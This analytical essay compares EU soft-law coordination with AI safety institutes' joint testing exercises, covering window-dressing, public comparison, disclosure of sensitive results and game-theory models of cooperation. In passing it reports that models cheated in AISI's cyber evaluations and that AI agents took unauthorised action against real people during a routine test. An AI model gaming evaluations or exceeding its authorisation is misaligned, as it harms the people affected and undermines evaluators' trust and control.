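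The report's detailed results and statistical analysis both show a decline for Model E, but its list of key findings wrongly names Model F. UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary, so a reader who followed the summary would adjust the wrong model.

Faults in the tests caused some of the agents' failures. A search of the logs found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the agents needed a file from the internet that their test environment could not reach, and both failed all ten attempts. In another, they were told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Every institute that used this version of the benchmark would have made the same mistake, so their scores would have agreed even though they were wrong.

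The published results also do not show whether the three institutes that ran these tests got the same scores. The statistical model estimates the effects of the benchmark, the AI model and the settings, but not the effect of the institute that ran the test. So far, only the first exercise has compared institutes with one another in its main results.

### Who designed, ran and annotated the tests

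An institute that runs a test learns different things than one that only reads the responses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published reports to classify what each member did in each exercise. Ten members took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, for a total of 29 records. Seven of these records list no specific role, because the report on the first exercise names only the three institutes that led it.

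The table shows what each institute did in each exercise. "Designed" means the institute contributed something new, such as tasks, metrics or its own variation of a test. Where an institute did several things, the table leaves out annotation and analysis.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
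| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Analysed | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Led, ran models | Annotated |
| Australia | Not documented | Designed, ran models | Designed, ran models |
| France | Not documented | Designed | Designed, ran models |
| South Korea | Not documented | Annotated | Designed, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Analysed | Ran models |
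| Kenya | Not documented | Annotated | Designed |
| Canada | Not documented | Annotated | Annotated |

Singapore and the United Kingdom led all three exercises and ran models in each. Many more countries took part in annotation. In July 2025, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated tasks and graded responses in their own languages, but they used Singapore's grading guide, and Singapore led the analysis.

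Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In February it annotated responses in Kiswahili and analysed the results. In July it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran these tasks, and the reports do not mention Kenya running any model itself. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not enable an institute to evaluate AI independently. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

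Wealth alone does not explain the division of work. Canada is much richer than Kenya, but both translated, annotated and analysed, and there is no record of either running models. They may have preferred to specialise, or they may have lacked the staff, the computing power or an invitation. The reports do not show which. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so the table may leave out undocumented roles.

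The division of work still matters for what the members could learn. Institutes that annotated learned where a judge model goes wrong in their language, which the leaders could not have discovered alone. But the annotating institutes had less opportunity to practise setting up a test, choosing token limits or finding faults in the code. The judge models were also least reliable in some of the languages whose speakers had the least control over the tests. Kenya ran no models, and the Network has no Indian member to represent Hindi and Telugu speakers.

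In contrast to Kenya, the United States became less involved over time. It helped to lead the first exercise, contributed only to the analysis of the second, and did not take part in the third. The reports give no reason. The July exercise still used a version of Cybench written by the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the country remained a member of the Network. A government can evidently supply tools for a common method without joining the tests, and it may have reasons to prefer a different standard.

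### Did the institutes change how they test?

The members applied lessons from one exercise to the next. After getting different scores in November 2024, they agreed on the cybersecurity prompts in advance. After the February 2025 exercise, they used two judge models instead of one and recorded whether a response made sense as well as whether it was safe. They also moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet, in line with Japan's criticism, although annotators could still look them up. EU peer reviews did not build on one another as systematically.

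Other advice had less effect. The February report recommended running every test several times. The July exercise did this for its cybersecurity tests, but its main results on fraud and data leaks again came from a single run. Seah and colleagues list this as a limitation but do not explain it. Time may have been the reason, since translating and annotating so many tasks already took a lot of work.

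All of these changes concern the joint exercises themselves. The reports do not cover whether any institute has changed how it tests models when it works alone. Singapore corrected its GSM8K score, but this does not show that it now checks the parsing in all its tests. The Network's July 2026 guidance recommends several practices that the exercises also support, such as reading transcripts and comparing judge models with people. This is evidence that the institutes agree on these practices in writing, but it does not show whether they follow them.

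The exercises also provide little evidence about the tests that matter most to governments. The members used mostly public benchmarks and, in the first two rounds, models that anyone could download. Logs and code from more sensitive tests would be harder to share. The members never had to decide whether a model was safe enough, so the exercises provide no evidence on whether their decisions would converge.

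The Network completed three exercises in nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no further published exercise by October 2026, 15 months after the third. AISI did not mention one in its account of the July 2026 Seoul meeting either. A useful next exercise would give every institute the same new model and benchmark, let each run the test in its usual way, and only then compare the code. If the scores were closer together than in November 2024, and the remaining gaps came from choices rather than errors, that would be some evidence that the institutes had changed the methods they use in their own testing.

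## Window-dressing in national reports and declared standards

Window-dressing means presenting existing or cosmetic measures as compliance with a common standard. EU governments could do this every time they wrote a national report. An AI institute can do it by announcing that it follows the Network's guidance without changing any of its tests.

### How a national report becomes display

Suppose a country has run an apprenticeship scheme since 1990. In 1998, the ministry lists the scheme in its action plan as a response to the EU's new six-month guideline for unemployed young people, and includes the budget and the number of apprentices. Every figure is correct, but no young person gets an offer any sooner. The EU expects a response to every guideline, and describing an old scheme is much less work than starting a new one.

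Radaelli (2003), in *The Open Method of Coordination*, finds that national plans "tend to be over-enthusiastic about the current situation" because governments report on their own policies. Radaelli would still leave the plans to governments, because writing them creates political commitment, but wants more independent reports from each country as well. Radaelli also finds that EU policy-makers relabelled practices as applications of the new method when they would have called them soft law or benchmarking a few years earlier.

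Few people had both the time and the incentive to scrutinize a report. The studies Kröger reviews describe too many documents, too little time to discuss them, and language barriers. They also describe plans that were "governmental reports rather than strategic plans". The reviewers came from other governments, which also had to submit reports and so had little reason to set a harsh precedent.

### Belgium and France

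Hamel and Vanhercke (2009), in *The open method of coordination and domestic social policy making*, asked whether the method in Belgium and France was window-dressing, a one-way influence or a reciprocal one. Kröger draws on this study for the reported improvements in statistics and in coordination between ministries. Kröger also cites it as finding that old and new participants had new opportunities to work on policy together, but that the political will to put the method into practice was lacking. Kröger does not separate the Belgian findings from the French ones.

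These results do not fit pure window-dressing, since a government that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to pay for better poverty statistics, which can embarrass it. But a government can improve its statistics and meetings without doing more for poor people, and the lack of political will suggests that this often happened.

More evidence that the influence was reciprocal comes from a project on which Hamel also worked, summarised by Vanhercke, Vanderborght and Verschraegen (2011) in *Sociaal Europa in Belgie*. Its researchers interviewed more than 100 people about EU influence on Belgian social policy between 1989 and 2009. They found that national governments influence the design of EU initiatives, which then affect policy at home. This makes window-dressing harder to recognise, since Belgium may have argued for the guideline that its older measure matches.

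Belgium's record on targets looks more like window-dressing. In 2001 only a minority of the fifteen member states included outcome targets in their social inclusion plans. Belgium was among the strongest supporters when EU leaders invited all fifteen to set targets for reducing poverty in March 2002. *The Operation of the Social Protection and Social Inclusion OMC in Belgium* (Vanhercke, 2007) reports that Belgium was the only member state with no quantified targets in its 2003 plan. The plan explained why several specific targets would be better than one general target, but did not set any.

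Vanhercke's explanation is that Belgian politicians could not agree on the targets. The country's regions and language communities control much of its social policy, including social housing, so the federal government could not set targets for them on its own. When a government supports a goal abroad before it has agreement at home, its report can therefore become window-dressing even if no one intends to deceive.

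Vanhercke rejects the idea that the method was mere window-dressing. Vanhercke (2009) argues that Belgian policy-makers used opportunities created by the method to discuss and reform the pension system. Vanhercke's *Has open coordination mattered?* adds that Belgian officials and campaigners picked the EU tools that suited their goals, and that in one case regional legislation made the use of these tools official. A later thesis, *Inside the Social Open Method of Coordination* (Van Hercke, 2016), describes the method as a "selective amplifier" that strengthens certain reform strategies under certain conditions.

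This is a plausible middle position, but Belgium is a favourable case. Vanhercke calls it a "most likely case" because the method suited Belgium's informal decision-making and its politicians' positive attitude to the EU. The same effects may be weaker elsewhere. Vanhercke also worked for a Belgian minister, which gave him good access but less distance from his subject.

Vanhercke also points out that many participants in the method strongly supported it while academics were dismissing it, and suggests that participants found it more useful than outsiders realised. That may be true, but their support could also mean that officials liked a process that let them look active with little effort.

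### When a government's words are used against it

Others can later hold a government to words it adopted for show, as Belgium's dispute over its poverty statistics illustrates.

In the late 1990s Belgium's national statistical institute had little expertise on poverty and relied on data from the universities of Liège and Antwerp. Eurostat adjusted these data for its European survey. For almost five years the Belgian institute, advised by the universities, disputed Eurostat's results, which indicated that poverty in Belgium was falling, while the Belgian data indicated that it was rising.

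Belgium then made common poverty indicators a priority of its 2001 EU presidency and pressed the EU to use them in its main yearly report on economic and social progress. At the end of 2002 the Commission confirmed that the 2003 edition would use some of them. If Belgium kept blocking its own data, it would be the only member state with no figures on social inclusion in a report it had helped to shape. It would also struggle to use the indicators in its national plan, although it had been urging other governments to do so.

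Two ministers told their staff to settle the dispute, and the staff reached a compromise in November 2002. Eurostat recalculated the figures, and Belgium's poverty rate came out 2% lower, in line with what the University of Antwerp had claimed for years. The statistical institute also built up the capacity to collect the data itself.

The case has two weaknesses as evidence for soft law. Belgium probably meant what it said about indicators, so the case shows that public commitments can bind a government, but not that insincere ones can. The EU was also replacing a survey based on a gentleman's agreement with one based on binding legislation, and Vanhercke gives this legal obligation much of the credit. However, the yearly report had no such legal force, and the first round of the new survey, which Belgium was in danger of missing, was still voluntary. Embarrassment and the prospect of a binding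 rule probably both contributed.

### A simple model of display

Belgium settled its statistical dispute but set no targets. A simple model, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, can illustrate why the same government might make a real change in one case and a cosmetic one in another.

Real change places a burden C on a government, and window-dressing places a burden R on it. Others expose the window-dressing with probability p, and exposure adds a burden S. The expected burden of window-dressing is therefore R + pS. Real change is less burdensome only if C < R + pS, or equivalently C − R < pS.

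| | Expensive change | Cheap change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of real change (C) | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of display (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of exposure (p) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of exposure (S) | 5 | 2 |
| Extra cost of real change (C − R) | 9 | 1 |
| Expected cost of exposure (pS) | 5 | 1.6 |
| Cheaper option | Display | Real change |

When real change is hard, display is the better option even though exposure is certain (p = 1), so more monitoring cannot help. That would change only if the penalty for exposure exceeded 9 or real change became easier. When real change is easy, it is the better option even though exposure is less likely and less painful. Monitoring matters in this case because display would become the better option if the probability of exposure fell below 50%.

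Belgium's missing targets resemble the expensive change. Its EU partners noticed the gap, but setting targets required a deal between several governments within Belgium, and the EU had no penalty for failing to set them. In the statistical dispute, failure would have been more embarrassing and a solution was easier to reach.

The model assumes that critics never mistake a real change for display. Suppose they make that mistake with probability q, and the government again loses S. Real change is then the better choice only if C − R is less than (p − q)S. In the cheap case, if q is 0.4, the right side falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and display becomes the better choice. A reviewer who accuses everyone of window-dressing therefore gives governments less reason to change than one who can tell real change from display.

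The model also leaves out the benefits of change. A government may want to reduce poverty, and an institute may want accurate tests, whether or not anyone is watching. These benefits lower the net cost of change, C, and can make it negative. Institutes have an advantage here, because a better test helps the people who run it almost immediately.

### Three tests for telling substance from display

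If a measure existed before the commitment, the commitment cannot have caused it, although it may have helped to keep it in place. A new measure can still lead to little action. Greece's 2005 law on lifelong learning, for example, had produced no significant initiative by 2007.

A measure is less likely to be window-dressing if it took money, time or political trouble that the government would otherwise have avoided. Belgium's statistical institute had to learn to do work that universities had done for it, whereas Greece could pass a law without spending much on training. This is only a clue, since a government can also spend a lot on a conference or a publicity campaign.

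The Antwerp researchers had the original data, so they could show that Eurostat's figures were doubtful. Without such access, readers can't reproduce a result and have to trust the government's account. Reproducing a result shows that it is sound, but not that the common standard led to it.

An institute could easily follow the letter of guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in the same way. The guidance says evaluators should check a judge model against a "representative sample" of human grades, but it gives no sample size. If a judge model grades 10% of responses wrongly, testers who check five randomly chosen responses will find no errors 59% of the time and can report that they validated the judge. If they check 50, they will find no errors only about 0.5% of the time, but they have to grade ten times as many responses by hand. A report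 that gives the sample size lets readers see how thorough the check was.

### Do the institutes follow their own guidance?

The guidance does not bind the Network's members, so an institute can ignore it without breaking a commitment. But the members recommend these practices to others, and their own reports are the obvious place to check whether they follow the practices themselves.

The timing makes it hard to credit the guidance with the good practices in these reports. AISI announced the guidance on 23 July 2026. Six days earlier, the American institute, then known as CAISI, had published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment already followed several of the recommendations. CAISI described its benchmarks in an appendix and explained that the error bars in its chart of results were standard errors. The summary chart had 95%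 intervals, which were also labelled, whereas the report on the first joint exercise gave no explanation of its margins.

The assessment also has a place for the developer's own results, and notes that Z.ai published none on cybersecurity. The guidance recommends checking for a weakened model, but to do that on these tests, the evaluators would have needed scores published by someone else.

The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about the same time as the guidance (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. TechInformed reports that it succeeded in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network. The Decoder adds that the simulation was not fully realistic because it had no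 active defence. Under the guidance, evaluators should consider or document the number of attempts, the starting conditions and the limits of a test. But the institutes had planned and run this assessment before the guidance appeared, and AISI had described the starting point of its simulated networks in an earlier July evaluation.

Three British evaluations did come out after the guidance. The table shows what AISI discloses about them in the short summaries on its publications list.

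| Evaluation | Published | What the summary states | Why it is outside the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra makes unauthorised attacks through other people's software | 28 September 2026 | The tests were simulations, and the comparison was with earlier OpenAI models | It tests an agent and its tendencies |
| Whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools | 26 October 2026 | The agents had limited information, and the purpose was to assess controls on access to such tools | It tests agents |
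| Whether filtering the training data of protein models makes them safer | 26 October 2026 | The filter was effective, but further training might undo it | It tests a safeguard |

The summaries make the purpose of each evaluation reasonably clear, which is one of the easiest recommendations to follow. They are too short to show whether the evaluators reported margins of error, repeated tests, recorded settings or checked any judge models. All three evaluations also fall outside the formal scope of the guidance, so AISI could have ignored every recommendation without contradicting the document.

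The American institute, which NIST now calls CAISSI, offers a better comparison. NIST lists a publication on GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model released on 14 August 2026. The short entry covers only the model's release, so it is no evidence about reporting. But the institute has now examined two models from the same company, one before the guidance and one after it. If the second report included practices missing from the first, such as a human check of the judge model, the guidance might have made a difference.

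A change in reporting at an institute such as Kenya's, which had less experience of running tests, would be stronger evidence of the guidance's effects than a change at the British or American institute. The guidance draws on advice from those two institutes, so their reports would probably match it anyway.

AISI has made some disclosures that would make little sense as window-dressing. Two days before the guidance was issued, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which casts doubt on its scores. Later it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test, and in October it published an analysis of what had gone wrong. Admitting such a failure could damage an institute's reputation and its access to models. These disclosures are good evidence that AISI is willing to publish bad news,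 but the guidance did not require them.

Outsiders may be able to reproduce some of the results. Moonshot AI later released Kimi K3 for download, so other institutes can run it, but they would also need the same simulated network, tools, instructions and starting access. One success in ten attempts is a very imprecise result, with a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 45%. If the true success rate were exactly 10%, another institute could do everything correctly and still see no successes in ten attempts about 35% of the time, which would seem to contradict the original result.

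AISI has made it easier for others to follow the guidance. It has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since 2024. By mid-October 2026 it had added a tool for determining when a test has been run enough times and another that helps evaluators check an agent's transcripts. In the model's terms, these tools reduce C, which can help even where nobody is likely to expose window-dressing.

The next round of guidance could be easier to evaluate if someone records members' practices beforehand. The Network's glossary recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before getting access to the model. If institutes published these plans with dates, it would be much easier to see when their methods changed. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do a task, a subject the Network's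 guidance left out. If the Network adopts a standard on it, members' earlier studies could show which practices were already in use.

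## Public comparison and pressure at home

Supporters of the EU method hoped that publicity could partly replace sanctions. The EU would publish figures showing that a country had, for example, unusually high long-term unemployment. Journalists there would report it, voters and opposition politicians would complain, and the embarrassed government would change its policy. Each step after publication depends on people the EU does not control. If journalists report half of the bad results, half of those reports embarrass the government, and half of the embarrassed governments change their policies, only one bad result in eight leads to reform.

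### The league tables that governments refused

In November 2004 Wim Kok's review group proposed making bad results more visible. The EU was using more than a hundred indicators for its Lisbon goals, so almost every country could come top on something. The group wanted to keep 14 and have the Commission rank all 25 member states on them every year. The Commission would praise the good performers and "castigate" the bad ones, an approach the group called "naming, shaming and faming". New members that started far behind would get credit for their progress.

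Even 14 indicators would have let governments choose which results to emphasize. In the group's figures for 2003, Ireland had the second-highest GDP per person of the fifteen older members, after Luxembourg, but also the highest poverty rate, at 21%. An Irish minister could have cited the GDP ranking, while an Irish anti-poverty campaigner could have cited the poverty ranking.

Several leaders disliked the idea. According to Carter in *Gemengde reacties op rapport-Kok inzake toestand van "Lissabon"*, German chancellor Gerhard Schröder reportedly called it "political suicide". Austrian chancellor Wolfgang Schüssel preferred to compare the EU as a whole with India, the United States and China.

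The Commission also backed away from naming and shaming. According to Agence Europe's *Barroso and Verheugen's plea convinces most MEPs apart from GUE and Greens*, commissioner Günter Verheugen said in 2005 that the new progress reports did not mean naming and shaming. In January 2006 the Commission assessed the first national reform programmes but refused to rank them, not wanting "a Eurovision song contest approach". According to CORDIS's *Commission offers 'fair and frank' assessment of national reform programmes*, it refused because countries started from different positions and because it thought shaming worked only for simple facts, such as whether a government had implemented an EU law.

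This distinction is sensible because a government that has not implemented a law has no one else to blame, whereas it may have inherited the causes of a low employment rate. The Commission still criticised individual countries, pointing out, for example, that Austria's employment rate for older workers was only 29%, one of the lowest in the EU. Some members of the European Parliament wanted it to go further. In CORDIS's *Commission tells Member States it's time to back up solid reform programmes*, Alexander Radwan asks for assessments that make clear how much progress each country has made.

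Rankings survived in social policy. Vanhercke and Lelie describe yearly reports with graphs that ranked countries on the agreed indicators. A 2008 report on child poverty graded countries on a six-level scale, from three pluses to three minuses. Yet according to its foreword, the indicators had "not been used to name and shame". When a government firmly objected to a figure, the Commission sometimes let it explain its concerns in a footnote.

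### What the newspapers reported

A published ranking puts little pressure on a government if nobody reads the ranking. GOVECOR's *EU Governance by self co-ordination*, the final report of an EU-funded research project, compares press coverage of the European Employment Strategy with coverage of national budget coordination, which had stricter rules. It uses six quality newspapers in Germany, France and Britain from 1997 to 2003.

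Coverage of both budget and employment coordination fell until early 2000. After that, newspapers wrote more about budgets, mainly because governments and the EU were arguing over the rules, but they almost stopped covering employment coordination. Articles about the employment strategy usually came from correspondents in Brussels, and politicians and journalists at home hardly ever responded to them. The researchers concluded that the strategy did virtually no damage to governments' reputations. *The Europeanization of Media Discourse* (Meyer 2005) also finds that budget coordination affected press debate more than employment coordination did, but Meyer worked on the GOVECOR project, so this is not independent confirmation.

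The threat of penalties cannot fully explain the difference. In 2001 Ireland received a reprimand under the EU's economic guidelines, which carried no fines, and the Irish press still covered it in headlines and editorials. A public dispute with one government over one budget may be more newsworthy than mild advice to every country. The reprimand was also the first of its kind, so later ones might have attracted less attention.

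The budget rules received more publicity than the employment guidelines, but governments on average followed them only a little better, which surprised the researchers.

### Using EU recommendations at home

People who already want a reform can also use an EU recommendation to argue for it, even without press coverage. A labour ministry can cite it in a dispute with the finance ministry, a union in wage talks, or a charity when it lobbies parliament. The German government, for example, cited the European Employment Strategy to defend the Hartz reforms.

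A German budget dispute shows how outside criticism can create pressure at home. In January 2002 the Commission proposed an early warning about Germany's deficit, and the German press criticised the government heavily. The federal government could not control public borrowing alone, because the German states run their own budgets. In March it reached an agreement with them on budget discipline, although not a strict one. German officials told the GOVECOR researchers that the controversy had helped, but the researchers do not claim to have proved this.

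In Ireland, the 2001 reprimand had the opposite effect. Critics of the Irish budget could have used it against the government, and early coverage was quite critical. But the government persuaded most journalists and other opinion leaders that the dispute was about the national interest and Ireland's right to set its own budget, which turned the reprimand into an argument for the policy it criticised.

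One likely reason for the difference is that the German government could pass the pressure on to the states, while the Irish government could only give in or fight. Germany also faced possible penalties later, so this case is weaker evidence for soft law than the Hartz reforms are.

Later evidence from the European Semester also suggests that domestic politics matters. *The Influence of the European Semester* (Bokhorst, 2022) studies the people who worked directly with the Semester's recommendations and traces indirect effects on the opening up of regulated professions in Italy. On wages, domestic groups have been better at resisting recommendations they dislike than at winning support for those they like.

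Campaigners have also made their own comparisons. In 2004, while officials were reviewing the British programme for people sleeping on the streets, FEANTSA, a federation of homelessness organisations, ran a "shadow" review by email. It asked members in many more countries whether the programme worked and would suit their own country, and published the answers. Caritas Europa, a network of Catholic charities, had its members score how far governments involved civil society in their social plans for 2006–08. The Commission helped fund such networks, so it was indirectly paying for blunter comparisons than governments would accept from the Commission. Vanhercke and Lelie describe these exercises but do not trace any policy change to them.

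### Who could an AI test embarrass?

A poor score on an EU indicator embarrasses a government. An AI test can embarrass the developer if its model helps a user commit fraud, or the institute that ran the test if the test is unreliable.

The Network does not rank its members. It named the tested models in its first two joint exercises but labelled them Models A to F in the third report. Seah and colleagues explain that test results were not the main focus because agent testing was so new. They disclose that Model B was available for download and Model A was not. Without the models' names, journalists cannot report whose agent failed more than half of its tasks, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model.

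Institutes have a reason to avoid embarrassing developers, because they have often depended on voluntary access. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, eight developers agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported the following year that the institute had struggled to get access. A company that expects bad publicity may be less willing to cooperate next time. But this cannot fully explain the letters, since the institutes did not need permission to test Model B. The British and American institutes also name models in their own assessments. Criticism of a company may be harder to publish when nine members have to agree to it.

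The members' own mistakes have been easier to see. The report on the first exercise gave each institute's score on the mathematics test, including the one that Singapore later corrected. This was unusually open, though admitting a mistake in a practice test of school mathematics does an institute little harm.

An institute could also use the Network's work to win arguments at home, as ministries have used EU recommendations. If a developer will not disclose which model version it provided, the institute can cite the Network's guidance that evaluators should record it. If a finance ministry doubts that human graders are worth paying for, the institute can show how many unacceptable answers the judge models missed.

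Canada offers a modest example. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a parliamentary briefing, lists joint tests with other Network members among the Canadian institute's activities, along with a $1 million partnership with the UK's AISI for research on AI alignment and an agreement with the Canadian company Cohere on safety research and testing. The government is using the Network to show that its institute is active, but the note does not present the Cohere agreement as a result of the joint tests. A budget request, access agreement or bill that cited a Network finding as a reason would be much stronger evidence.

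### Candour against publicity

Officials tend to admit problems more readily in private. GOVECOR studied four committees that prepare EU decisions on economic and social policy and found that discussion was more open in committees whose meetings were less public. The Economic and Financial Committee, which kept no public record of its meetings, seemed to benefit most from this privacy. Members of the employment and social committees had more contact with outside groups and bargained more.

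The committees differed in more than secrecy. Members of the economic committees were trained economists who shared many assumptions, and they agreed partly by leaving out other views. Discussion also depended on the task, and it turned into bargaining when members had to settle the wording of a recommendation.

Private comparison can still put pressure on participants. One Swedish official said nobody wants to be "the worst one in the class". But voters, journalists and campaigners cannot use findings that are kept from them. The Commission tried to combine public and private comparison by publishing rankings while keeping some outside experts' assessments of national reports confidential, so that the experts would be frank.

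Whether closed meetings or public reports lead to more corrected faults depends on how much less willing institutes are to admit faults in public. Suppose ten institutes each discover a fault in their tests. In a closed meeting, eight admit it and four of those fix it after advice from colleagues. If only three would admit the fault in a public report, at most three faults would be fixed. If six would admit it publicly, public reporting would do better as long as at least five of them then fixed it.

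### Publishing methods but withholding dangerous details

The institutes also have to protect information that could help attackers. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, proposes that evaluators in general be as open as possible by default but adjust the details to the audience.

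Suppose an institute tests whether a model can find mistakes in instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Under the Canadian proposal, it might share the following:

| Audience | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The purpose, method, model version, settings, score, margin of error, limitations and any conflicts of interest |
| Trusted governments and institutes | Sensitive questions or attack methods, under controls and where they have a legitimate need |
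| The developer | Detailed weaknesses that it needs to fix |

The institute would withhold the questions but could describe how it wrote and checked them, perhaps with a few harmless examples. Withholding the questions need not weaken outside pressure, because a journalist can report that a named model scored 83% without knowing them. The margin of error helps prevent unfair comparisons. In the Canadian essay's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87% may be no better.

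By contrast, the report on the third joint exercise describes the tasks, the grading and many of the faults in detail, but hides the names of the models. Other evaluators can learn from it, but it puts hardly any pressure on developers. The Canadian essay, published a year after the exercise, recommends that evaluators specify which model and version they tested.

Institutes may also withhold harmless questions, because developers could train new models on them. The Canadian institute suggests keeping some questions private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. The right number to withhold is unsettled, but a small private part is a weak check. Suppose a benchmark has 200 equally difficult questions, and a model scores 80% on the public ones and 60% on the private ones. If only 20 questions are private, the gap is less than two standard errors and could be due to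 chance. If 150 are private, the gap is almost three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the model was trained on the public questions, but outsiders can then check only a quarter of the test.

The proposal handles dangerous information better than embarrassing information. EU officials kept quiet about weak policies because admitting them was awkward, not because the information could help an attacker. According to the Canadian essay, awkwardness does not justify secrecy, and evaluators should disclose errors, limitations and their relationship with the developer. But each institute decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has withheld instructions for making a weapon or evidence of a badly designed test.

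Another institute in the Network could inspect the withheld material and say publicly whether the published report describes it fairly, since the essay already includes members among the trusted parties that may receive sensitive results. This would put pressure on the institute that published the report only if the reviewing institute was willing to publish an unfavourable verdict.

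## When agreement holds without enforcement

An institute that inspects another's withheld results risks a useful relationship if it publishes an unfavourable verdict, and nobody can force it to publish. Whether it keeps a promise to do so depends on what it gains by keeping or breaking that promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, compares agreements using a payoff table, in which each cell shows how well two parties do under one combination of choices. An agreement holds without enforcement if neither party can do better by breaking it alone. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the incentives.

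### Log formats: any common standard will do

Two institutes want to read each other's logs. Each can store its logs in format X or format Y.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 1 |
| A uses format Y | A 1, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If both institutes use format X, one that switches to Y alone lowers its payoff from 3 to 1. The same is true if both use Y and one switches to X, so either format holds without enforcement once both have adopted it. Each institute only needs to know which format the other is using.

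Something similar has happened with testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use the British tool Inspect. No rule required them to. But the same article points out that British firms would have an advantage if Inspect became the industry standard, because they could hire people already trained on it. Singapore might reasonably prefer its own tool, Moonshot.

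### Elicitation effort: each prefers its own standard

Suppose the institutes have to agree on how much effort to put into capability elicitation. Institute A has plenty of staff and computing power and prefers a thorough standard, while Institute B has little of either and prefers a quick one. Both want comparable scores.

| | B is thorough | B is quick |
|---|---|---|
| A is thorough | A 4, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |
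| A is quick | A 1, B 1 | A 2, B 4 |

Either standard holds here too once both institutes adopt it. If A uses the thorough standard, B gets 2 by matching it and only 1 by using the other. The difficulty is in first agreeing on which standard to adopt, and the institute that writes the first draft has an advantage.

The thorough standard also fails if B gains too little from it. Suppose B's payoff when both are thorough is 0.5 instead of 2. B does better by testing quickly, which gives it 1. If A pays B 1 for each thorough test, B gets 1.5 and keeps to the standard. A is left with 3, which is still more than the 2 it would get if both tested quickly. Payments can therefore sustain such an agreement, provided that B receives them only for thorough tests it has completed.

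The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open in its July guidance whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

### Risk thresholds: a reason to be lenient

A risk threshold is the score at which an institute would warn its government or ask a developer for stronger safeguards. Two countries are both safer if their institutes both set strict thresholds. But a developer may prefer to work with whichever institute is more lenient. That institute would then get earlier access to models, and its country might get new offices and jobs.

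| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A is lenient | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A gets 1 more by being lenient than by being strict, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both are therefore lenient and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. If they make this choice only once, an agreement to be strict does not hold on its own.

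An agreement without enforcement may hold if the institutes expect to keep working together. Suppose each institute values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one and responds to a breach by being lenient from then on. Staying strict is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking the agreement is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Staying strict is better if *d* is above one third. If the breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the institute that broke the agreement gets 4 twice, and *d* has to be above about 0.58. The agreement can therefore hold among institutes that value future rounds less if they notice breaches sooner.

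Institutes may also not know at what point a model becomes dangerous. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players could pay to avoid a disaster. When players were unsure how much was needed or how bad the disaster would be, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha focuses mainly on developers, but institutes have the same problem, because nobody knows exactly which test score signals a serious threat.

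Institutes probably still have little incentive to be lenient. Most cannot approve or block a model, so a developer gains little from a lenient verdict, and the joint testing exercises involved no such verdicts. The incentive will grow if thresholds come to have legal or commercial consequences.

It could then spread to elicitation. In the earlier laboratory example, elicitation raised the model's score from 40% to about 60%. If two institutes agree to act at 50%, one of them can still let the model pass by making little effort to elicit its abilities, so an agreement on thresholds is worth little without one on elicitation.

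### The shadow of law

A credible prospect of binding rules if voluntary cooperation fails can affect whether institutes cooperate. This effect is called the shadow of law. In the third table, an institute gains 1 by being lenient. If leniency brings a 20% chance of a binding rule, that rule has to lower the institute's payoff by more than 5 to remove the incentive to be lenient.

If governments ignored the European Employment Strategy's guidelines, the Commission could not credibly threaten a directive, because the treaty rules out harmonising national laws through employment coordination. The strategy's modest effect on policies is therefore weak evidence about what soft law can do when legislation is a real possibility.

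Business taxation is a better test, and it resembles the third table, because a country can attract companies by taxing them less than its neighbours do. In 1997 EU finance ministers adopted a code of conduct that no court could enforce. They promised to withdraw tax breaks that unfairly drew business from other countries. Two years later, a group chaired by the British minister Dawn Primarolo listed 66 harmful schemes, 40 of them in member states and the rest in territories such as Gibraltar. Governments later abolished or changed most of them.

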